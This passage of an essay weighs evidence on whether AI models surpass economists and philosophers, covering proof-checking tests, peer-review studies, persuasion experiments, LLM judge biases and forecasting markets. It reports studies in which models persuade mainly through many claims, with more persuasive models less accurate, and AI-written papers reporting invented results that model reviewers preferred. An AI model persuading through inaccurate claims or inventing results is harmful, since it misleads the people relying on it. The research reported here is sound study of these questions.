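Theory allows a firmer test, because a single counterexample shows that a theorem is false. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) gave models four published papers with errors he had helped to identify or correct, and he judged the answers himself. Three of the papers are about bubbles, in which an asset costs more than the present value of its future dividends, and the fourth is about wealth inequality.

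| Paper | Gemini's first answer | Claude Opus 4.8's first answer | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985) | Sound | Correct | Correct result, but gaps in the proof |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | Sound | Essentially correct | Found the error and repaired the proof |
| Miao and Wang (2018) | Accepted the claim | Rejected the claim | Rejected the claim |
| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | Sound | Correct | Found the main gaps |

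Kocherlakota's proof relied on a tempting but false step. It assumed that if a sequence never settles down, it must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. ChatGPT's counterexample was

*a*ₜ = sin(log(*t* + 1)).

The change from one term to the next is at most 1/*t*, so by the thousandth term it is no more than 0.001. But the sequence swings between −1 and 1 forever, because the swings take longer and longer. Kocherlakota's theorem was still true, and Toda considers ChatGPT's new proof more elegant than the one he had co-written.

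Toda concludes in his abstract that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. His results on the other papers are more favourable to ChatGPT, which raised the main problem in its first answer each time. But corrections or critiques of all three had been public for at least a year, so the model might have seen them in training. Toda's question about Miao and Wang also pointed at the disputed definition.

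Tirole's theorem is the best test, because the correction appeared in a journal only in May 2026, the month of the experiment. A draft had been online since July 2025, but a model that had memorized it would probably not have accepted the theorem, as every model did at first, including Refine, a commercial service for checking papers. According to the theorem, the economy must have a bubble under certain conditions. In his proof, Tirole assumes that the interest rate settles at a particular level as dividends become negligible relative to the economy. He overlooks the possibility that capital shrinks towards zero while the interest rate rises without limit.

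When Toda asked about that step, ChatGPT identified the gap. After several more prompts, it produced a complete counterexample, different from the published one. The other models needed more help. Claude, for example, proposed a counterexample that violated one of the theorem's assumptions.

This evidence comes from one paper and one economist's choice of questions, and stronger models have appeared since. Many people had also failed in the same way. Economists had cited Tirole's article more than 2,000 times in four decades, and Toda suspects that referees in economic theory seldom read proofs. He thinks a competent economist with a frontier model would already do better than the typical referee. His results seem to support this, provided the economist has some idea of which step to doubt.

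### Which stages models have passed

| Stage | Best-supported conclusion | Sense of surpassing | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting experiments | Level with pooled experts on one study | Accuracy | Results of the experiment |
| Predicting events | Ahead of every other entrant in one contest | Accuracy | Events |
| Analysing a given dataset | At least level with a typical team | Craft | Mostly models, some human experts |
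| Writing a whole paper | Well behind leading journals | Craft | Models |
| Checking a proof | Better than a typical referee with a person's guidance | Craft | One economist |

Models have probably passed the typical social scientist at short-range forecasting and at carrying out an analysis that someone else has specified. The evidence for forecasting is stronger because the forecasts were scored against what happened. In data analysis, the true effects remain unknown, and agents might have ranked highly because their code was thorough and their reports were tidy.

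Models have not shown that they can choose questions as well as leading economists, or explain an effect as convincingly once they have found it. None of these studies documents a discovery about society that specialists had looked for and missed, though most did not try to find one. APE may be the most likely to produce such a discovery, since it had already written about a thousand papers by April 2026. But somebody would have to pick it out from the rest, and the project warns that nobody has peer-reviewed its papers and that governments should not base policy on them.

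## Whether people could recognise work better than their own

Experts can often recognise good work they could not have produced, as when a mathematician follows a proof she would never have found. But when recognising good work takes as much ability as producing it, experts who lack that ability may dismiss better work because it looks wrong to them, or admire worse work because it pleases them.

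We can state the problem with Bayes' theorem. Let *a* be the probability that experts approve of a work that really is better than their own, and *b* the probability that they approve of one that isn't. Then

odds that the work is better, given approval = prior odds × *a*/*b*.

Approval triples the odds if *a* is 60% and *b* is 20%, but leaves them unchanged if both are 60%. For ordinary papers, an editor can estimate the two figures by checking which ones held up. Nobody can do this for work beyond the experts, because someone would first have to identify that work. *a* could even be lower than *b*, in which case approval would count against the work.

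Experts are unreliable judges even of work at their own level. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) notes that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. Reviewers are also influenced by who wrote a paper. Huber and colleagues sent 3,300 potential reviewers a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. Among those who saw only the little-known author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 23% of those who saw the laureate's.

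Reviewers may be especially bad at recognising good new ideas. According to *Emerging trends in peer review*, reviewers initially rejected many papers that later won their authors Nobel Prizes. These cases are memorable, and nobody has counted the strange papers that reviewers were right to reject. But these cases show that *a* can be low for the work we most want to find.

### Persuasion and truth

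A persuasive model could also raise *b*. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had models and people argue for British policy positions in text conversations with members of the public, who were not told which they were talking to. The people arguing included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the positions, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and the models raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Of the members of the public who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

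The models' advantage came mainly from quantity. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

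An earlier experiment also suggests this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Specialists should be harder to mislead than the public. In the 2026 experiments, the models' lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. The results show that being convinced is poor evidence that the supporting claims are true, although they do not show that models talked people into false conclusions, because policy positions have no agreed true answer. Philosophers may not be much harder to mislead than the public about free will, where few steps in an argument are facts a reader could look up.

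### Models as judges

Models could judge the work instead, if their ratings reflect its quality. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) removed author and journal names from 1,000 articles in 100 ranked economics journals and had four models rate them. All four gave higher ratings to articles from higher-ranked journals. For the model that did this best, the pattern was clear when it read half or all of an article but not when it read only the first 1%, so it was responding to more than the title and opening.

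However, in the same study, GPT-4o mini rated 120 fake papers written by models about half a point higher, on a six-point scale, than articles from the top 25 journals, after an adjustment for length. The adjustment is rough because the fake papers averaged 1,400 words, while the whole collection averaged 12,000. All of these models are now old. Journal rank is also an imperfect measure of quality. A model that had learned what prestigious articles look like could give ratings that closely match journal rank without being able to recognise a better article.

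*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) compared AI-written and human-written papers on the same machine-learning topics. Model reviewers preferred the AI paper in 66% of pairs and the human one in 26%, but human judges did not share this preference. The AI papers reported invented results, which a model had predicted without running any experiments.

Recent results conflict on whether models favour their own writing in particular or any model's writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model ranked its own medical answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable preference for a model's own text beyond a general preference for model-written text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models compared selections of story constraints,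 which carry no writing style. The models showed no self-preference when they judged blind, but did when a selection was labelled as their own.

Style and labels therefore seem to explain much of the bias. Style is harder to hide than labels. Even with the labels hidden, a panel of models from different companies could still favour an AI-written essay over a philosopher's because the models prefer the same style.

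In Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish*, Andrew Maynard, an academic who writes about technology, describes spending three days editing the prose of a paper that Claude Fable 5 had drafted from his earlier work. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all preferred the unedited version. He thinks they are wrong about how the paper reads to a person, but he wonders whether his taste is out of date. This is only one paper, but it is hard to say who could settle the disagreement.

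Experts and models are easier to compare on small points. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The model could make at most five criticisms, while human reviews averaged nearly nine, so it may have kept only its strongest. Even so, this is good evidence that specialists can recognise reviewing that is better than their colleagues'. They could do this because each criticism concerned one specific point in a paper on their subject. It is much harder to judge in this way whether a new theory of free will is better than existing ones.

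### Understanding, authorship and trust

Some philosophers think that the need for human judgement counts against the idea of AI surpassing experts. In Digressions Impressions' *No, AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, Eric Schliesser starts from Terence Tao's comparison of AI tools to a helicopter that takes you straight to your destination, so you miss what the journey would have taught you. Schliesser argues that an answer is fragile if nobody can survey the steps that led to it. In his view, someone very skilled has to check it, because any machine that did the checking would be opaque too. As models solve the easy problems, checking becomes harder, which makes genuine experts more valuable.

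This is a good argument that experts will still be needed, but models could surpass them anyway. A tennis match needs an umpire, but the umpire doesn't have to be better at tennis than the players. It also matters whether the hidden steps are the ones that led the model to its answer or the ones that support it. Nobody knows how a model came up with each step of a Lean proof, but conventional software can check every step. An essay's argument is likewise on the page. Schliesser's worry is strongest when a model gives only a verdict, such as that compatibilism is 90% likely to be true.

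Eric Schwitzgebel argues that human authorship is evidence of quality when choosing what to read. He adds that agreeing with a model's draft is no substitute for writing, because experts' word choices reflect distinctions they may not know they are making. In comments on Daily Nous, Dale Miller replied that authorship matters much less once a paper has appeared in a leading journal. Another commenter answered that papers in those journals vary a great deal, and that the author has usually thought hardest about the subject. Eli Alshanetsky objected that no public method can verify who wrote a text, so a rule against AI authorship would depend on honesty and suspicion.

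Authorship changes the prior odds in the formula, but strong evidence from another source can outweigh it. How authorship changes the odds depends on the track record of each kind of author. If models came to write better philosophy than most philosophers, the same reasoning would favour reading the models.

One commenter had stopped assuming that a difficult passage would make sense if Claude had written it, though difficult passages by people had usually seemed worth the struggle. This distrust is sensible while many of Claude's difficult passages are confused, but it would also lead readers to give up on a model's best work, which is likely to be difficult.

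Dan Kaufman objects that philosophy was never about accumulating answers. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, he compares it to literature, which expresses a particular person's outlook and voice. If he is right, a model could answer every question correctly without doing what philosophers do. A.B. Jimenez-Cordero replied that philosophers do accumulate results about which arguments fail and which versions of a theory survive. Models might become superhuman at working these out, since much of the work is trying many combinations of claims and objections.

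Another commenter argued that working something out may be valuable for the philosopher who does it, even if a model could do it faster. This seems right, and it is a reason to keep doing philosophy, but it doesn't show that models can't do it better. A model might also help people to understand more. To find out, researchers would have to test whether its readers could answer new objections. Asking readers whether they understand more isn't enough, because in the persuasion experiments, people's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

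### Planted errors

A judge's reliability is easier to measure if somebody has put known errors into the work. Suppose a judge, human or model, reads 40 papers that each contain one serious planted flaw, mixed with many sound ones. Let *d* be the share of flawed papers it flags and *f* the share of sound papers it wrongly flags. If half of all new papers are seriously flawed, the probability that a paper is sound when the judge passes it is

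(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *f*) + (1 − *d*)].

How many of the 40 a judge must catch depends on its false alarms and on what we want from the verdict. In the table, a judge counts as better than random flagging if random flagging, at the same false-alarm rate, would have less than a 5% chance of catching as many.

| False alarms (*f*) | Catches needed to beat random flagging | Catches needed for a passed paper to be 90% likely to be sound | Chance that a flagged paper is then flawed |
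|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 36 | 90% |
| 50% | 26 | 38 | 66% |
| 90% | 40 | 40 | 53% |

If a judge raises few false alarms, catching eight of the 40 flaws shows that it has some skill, but it must catch 36 before its approval is strong evidence that a paper is sound. A judge that flags nearly everything can catch all 40 flaws, but its flag on a new paper is almost no evidence of a flaw. Forty papers is also a small sample, so a judge that catches 36 might have a true detection rate of only 77%, in which case a paper it passed would be about 80% likely to be sound. If only a tenth of new papers were flawed, half the flags from the judge in the first row would be false alarms.

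Current models have not clearly reached this standard. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many were false. If 5% were false, about 93% of papers would receive at least one false criticism. A useful judge therefore has to say which of its criticisms are serious enough to justify rejecting the paper.

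*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) did measure false alarms, using clean copies of 30 papers in astrophysics and machine learning. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. If a judge caught 28 of the 40 flawed papers and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones, its approval would be useful but far from decisive evidence, raising the probability that a paper is sound from 50% to 75%.

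Errors in a paper's reasoning may be harder to find. The best AI reviewer in *ProReviewer* (2026) caught 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion, though it used a small model. Human reviewers also missed most of the planted errors in a test by the medical journal *BMJ*. They found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

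The test only covers errors that somebody knows how to plant. A philosopher could slip a change in the meaning of "could have done otherwise" into an essay, but not a false premise that every philosopher accepts. Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure. A paper without errors may also be trivial, so passing this test shows that a judge can reject bad work but doesn't show that it can recognise great work.

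### Predictions, agreement and conversion

Successful predictions can support work that nobody fully understands. For example, the text of a newly read Herculaneum scroll might support a model's reconstruction of a lost argument, although a rival reconstruction might predict the same words. Most claims in ethics can't be tested this way because they don't predict anything that anyone could observe.

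Agreement between independently trained models is another possible sign of truth. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If the second model repeats the first's answer on half of the questions, that falls to 86%. Models do seem to make many of the same judgments. Kim and colleagues found that 21% of criticisms overlapped between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3% between pairs of human reviewers. Using different models still helps to find faults, since pooling all the systems in Litvak's test raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. But when several models agree that an argument is sound, they may all have missed the same fault.

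An argument that converts its opponents looks more impressive, because they had a reason to resist it. But the persuasion experiments show that quick conversions are weak evidence that an argument is good. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and the models' effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The experiments suggest a harder and fairer test, which would give opponents a short written argument, access to the best replies and a year to think. If most utilitarians gave up utilitarianism under those conditions, that would be much better evidence than a change of mind after a 14-minute chat. It would not be proof, because whole professions can adopt a mistaken view and keep it.

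Judges can also assess an argument before they know its conclusion. Experiments have shown that reviewers prefer papers with positive results even when the methods are identical, and hiding the results would remove that bias. A philosopher could similarly rate each premise and inference in an argument about free will before seeing the conclusion. This would work badly for famous arguments, because every specialist would guess the conclusion.

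Hiding the conclusion from a judge can also remove relevant evidence. Zeno argued that a runner can never finish a race, because he must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on forever. People were right to reject this long before anyone could convincingly explain which step was wrong, because they knew that runners do finish races. A judge who saw only the steps might have accepted the argument.

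## Forecasts of whether and when it will happen

Anyone forecasting that models will surpass philosophers has to decide in advance who will judge the work, what they will compare it with and how much better it must be. The few forecasts on the subject differ widely on these choices, so averaging their probabilities makes little sense.

### Bets on AI philosophy

The most carefully specified forecast comes from Manifold, a prediction site where people trade mostly in play money and the price works as a probability. For the question *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, Jacob Pfau planned to recruit three judges who had a philosophy degree or were studying for one. Each would read short summaries of three ideas from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard reference work, and one original idea from an AI, then rank the four by how impressive they would be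 coming from a peer. The answer would be Yes if at least two judges ranked the AI's idea third or better. Pfau could pick the AI's most promising ideas.

The price on Manifold was 26% in November 2024, had fallen to 17% by April 2025, and was 16% on 14 December 2025, less than three weeks before the market was due to close. These prices reflect traders' expectations of the test, not the judges' rankings of the ideas.

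Pfau, who had bet on Yes himself, thought the price was too low because the test was so noisy. Let *p*₀ be the chance that the AI idea beats one encyclopedia idea. He estimated the chance of passing one judge as

*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)³,

and the chance of passing at least two of three as 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With *p*₀ = 0.25, these come to 58% and about 62%.

He suspected that this was an overestimate, and the formula does have a flaw. The same AI idea appears in all three comparisons, so a weak idea will tend to lose all of them. An AI idea of exactly encyclopedia quality should come last of four a quarter of the time, but the formula gives one-eighth. A simple correction is to give each encyclopedia idea a weight of 3 and the AI idea a weight of 1, then draw first, second and third place in proportion to the weights. The AI idea still wins a quarter of paired comparisons, and it comes last with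 probability

9/10 × 6/7 × 3/4 ≈ 0.58.

It therefore passes one judge 42% of the time and the whole test 38% of the time. An AI whose ideas usually lost to the encyclopedia's would still have had more than a one-in-three chance of passing, so a Yes would have been weak evidence that it had reached the encyclopedia's standard.

A second Manifold market, *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write an original article*, uses a harder test of craft. Traders bet on whether one of 26 leading philosophy journals will accept a paper written entirely by AI. Humans may not even suggest the topic, and neither the editor nor the referees may know that an AI wrote the paper. Largely mathematical or empirical papers don't count. The implied probability was 49% in April 2025 and 45% in late June, when only 46 people had traded.

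One trader objected that an academic would have to risk their career by posing as the author and then confessing. The price therefore partly reflects how likely anyone is to try. Acceptance is also rare for human authors. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophy’s Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025), *The Journal of Philosophy* received 403 submissions in the first half of 2025. By 1 July, it had accepted one of them, and 108 were still in progress.

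The AI may make any number of submissions, as long as each journal has only one of its papers at a time. If each decision takes 80 days, the AI could make more than a hundred submissions a year across 26 journals. If each submission had an independent 3% chance of acceptance, a hundred of them would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one acceptance. The question could therefore resolve Yes even if the AI's average paper was no better than an ordinary submission.

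The political scientist Yascha Mounk thinks models are already close to the level of human experts. Digressions & Impressions' *When Mind and Phil Review are publishing papers by Claude 7.3* reports his claim that commercial models can write humanities articles with relatively little human guidance, or soon will be able to. His claim concerns skill at writing articles rather than the ability to make new discoveries.

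Traders in Manifold's *Will AI create philosophy before 2030?* disagreed about what discovery would require. One thought an AI was much more likely to produce an idea as interesting as longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority, than one that academics would adopt as widely. The trader expected the first clever-sounding AI philosophy to be poor but attract attention for its novelty, and better work to appear one to three years later with less publicity. If so, a question that counts citations could resolve Yes too early, and one about quality could resolve Yes with little notice.

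### Odds without a date

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that a world with superintelligent AI would have a vast amount of intellectual labour for inventing new training methods. Another is that philosophers rarely have to wait for experiments, so progress could be quick once it began. Even if AIs don't find the right answers, Bentham's Bulldog thinks they will probably get closer to them than people do.

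This estimate is about accuracy and has no date. It also combines uncertainty about whether moral questions have right answers with uncertainty about whether AI could find them. To reach 60% overall, someone who gives an 80% chance that right answers exist must be 75% confident that AI could find them if they do (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). Nobody could check the estimate without already knowing the answers, so it is more useful as a summary of one careful writer's opinion than as a prediction.

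The sceptical forecasts are also hard to score. In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl doubted that systems similar to the best ones then available would independently produce philosophy of a quality and creativity that interests us, and expected them to be useful for mapping the existing literature instead. A better model can't refute his claim, because he limited it to systems like those of the time. In Leiter Reports, Dan Kaufman asks how software could help a philosopher understand things it can't feel, see, hear or care about, and even an excellent essay by a model wouldn't refute that objection.

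### Surveys about AI in general

In the largest surveys, respondents estimate when machines will outperform people at everything. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts in autumn 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). AI Impacts carried out the next round in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute put a different question to its own panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

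| Who answered | What machines must do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 2042 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 2098 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

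The dates for the first two definitions are more than half a century apart, even though the definitions sound nearly equivalent, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. They also found that researchers who named the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The published date combines both sets of answers.

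The samples may be skewed too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio notes that the 2024 survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from. Only about a tenth of those invited replied.

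The main problem, which better surveys would not fix, is that these definitions depend on whichever task or job machines master last. "Every task" includes wiring a new house. If models surpassed economists in 2030 and philosophers in 2035 but no robot could replace an electrician until 2060, the definitions would not be met until 2060. Even if they excluded physical work, a long list of occupations would delay the date. If ten occupations each independently had a 90% chance of being automated by a given year, the chance that all ten had been automated by then would be only 35%.

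A forecast for all occupations therefore gives only the latest date for any one of them. If the panel's definition is met in 2050, models will have surpassed most professional philosophers by then, but they could have done so twenty years earlier. The definition does not cover surpassing the best philosopher or the field as a whole. The panel's question resolves by whether most panellists agree that such AI exists, so they would still have to decide what it means to be better at philosophy.

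Definitions based on exams can be too easy to meet. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus asks for a "weakly general" AI that can hold a convincing conversation, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do school mathematics and play an old video game. A model could do all this and still be unable to write a publishable paper on free will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is closer to the subject, since it mentions extrapolations that suggest research-level performance across specialised scientific fields within a few years. But its example of models surpassing experts is a science test with an answer key.

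Some surveys touch on the social sciences. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that machines would be among the last to automate, and 77 answers were in life, physical and social science, a category that includes economists and psychologists. Only computing and mathematics had more, with 91. Models have since advanced fastest in computing and mathematics, so respondents may mainly have thought their own kind of work was difficult. Sixty economists took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), but its questions were about science and medicine, such as whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Their answers are therefore little guide to when a model will surpass economists at tasks such as designing a minimum-wage study.

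### Which way past forecasts were wrong

Early enthusiasts were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would prove an important new theorem, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. It took forty years for a computer to beat the world chess champion, and psychologists still state most of their theories in words.

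Some recent forecasts about mathematics instead underestimated how fast AI would progress. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 expected it to take 22 years for AI to be able to prove theorems worthy of top journals, and 27 years to be able to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof about three years after the survey.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, the median forecast was 1.1 and the best model scored 1.13. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%.

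People who extrapolated trends also seem to have been roughly right about forecasting itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* recalls that they had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and argues that this is now happening. One founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months is weak evidence, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. The AI win in the 2026 Metaculus Cup is better evidence because everyone could see who entered.

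Forecasts about AI in philosophy have a mixed record. Descartes was wrong about talking machines, and the philosophers in the study by Meng and colleagues kept their doubts even as their own blind ratings of the models rose. But the commenter who claimed in 2024 that GPT could easily earn a PhD on any philosophical topic was too optimistic. In a July 2026 comment on Daily Nous, Eric Steinhart said that AIs were good at combining old ideas but didn't seem to be producing many deep new insights. He allowed that a recently claimed proof might signal a higher level of ability in mathematics, and that autumn's results bore this out. Strohmaier still knew of no well-documented solution in philosophy in October.

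Sceptics have recently underestimated models on checkable questions and on short pieces of philosophical writing. So far there is no comparable evidence that sceptics have underestimated models on philosophical discovery. Their mistakes about mathematics do not mean that they must be wrong about philosophical discovery too.

### Three questions that could be settled

The following questions fix the judge, the comparison group and the threshold in advance.

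| | Craft | Accuracy | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do referees prefer AI philosophy papers to ones that journals have accepted? | Does a model predict new social-science experiments better than specialists do together? | Has an AI found a lasting new argument about free will? |
| Resolves | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2033 |
| Judge | Three referees for each pair of papers, who don't know which is which | The results of 100 experiments, scored by squared error | Five compatibilists, five incompatibilists and five undecided specialists, all named in 2027 |
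| Comparison group | 100 papers accepted in 2028 by ten named journals and new to the referees | The average forecast of 20 specialists per experiment, working without AI | All arguments on the subject that people first publish in ten named journals in 2028 |
| Yes if | Most referees prefer the AI paper in at least 60 of the 100 pairs | The model's average error is lower, and its error is lower on at least 60 experiments | An AI argument published in 2028 is in the top three of each group's ranking |

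For the craft question, one named system would receive the topic of each accepted paper and write a single paper on it, with no human editing. This would prevent anyone from submitting only the best of many attempts. If referees had no preference overall, the AI would win 60 or more pairs only about 3% of the time. The test would supply the comparison with human work that the *AI Philosophy Competition* lacks. Accepted papers are a high standard, so a model could fail this test and still write better than the typical philosopher. Referees should also say which paper they think an AI wrote, since a narrow No would be weak evidence about the quality of the AI papers if referees had recognised them and marked them down for that reason.

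The accuracy question uses squared error to penalise exaggerated predictions of effect sizes, like GPT-4's. The organisers would name one model and store its forecasts before anyone collected data. Otherwise they could test many models and report only the one that scored best by chance. GPT-4 had roughly matched the pooled experts in one study by 2024, so this is probably the most likely of the three questions to resolve Yes.

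The discovery question allows five years for critics to respond. Its panel would rank arguments by novelty and by how well they have survived objections, not by citations. Each group would rank separately, so an argument couldn't succeed merely by pleasing the largest camp. The AI's operators would have to publish their prompts and working records by the end of 2028 to show that no person supplied the central idea. An argument would not count if anyone found it in an earlier text. The specialists would probably know by 2033 which arguments came from an AI, so this test could not be blind. A Yes might also mean little if 2028 were a poor year for human work on free will, because the AI would then have to beat only a few minor refinements.
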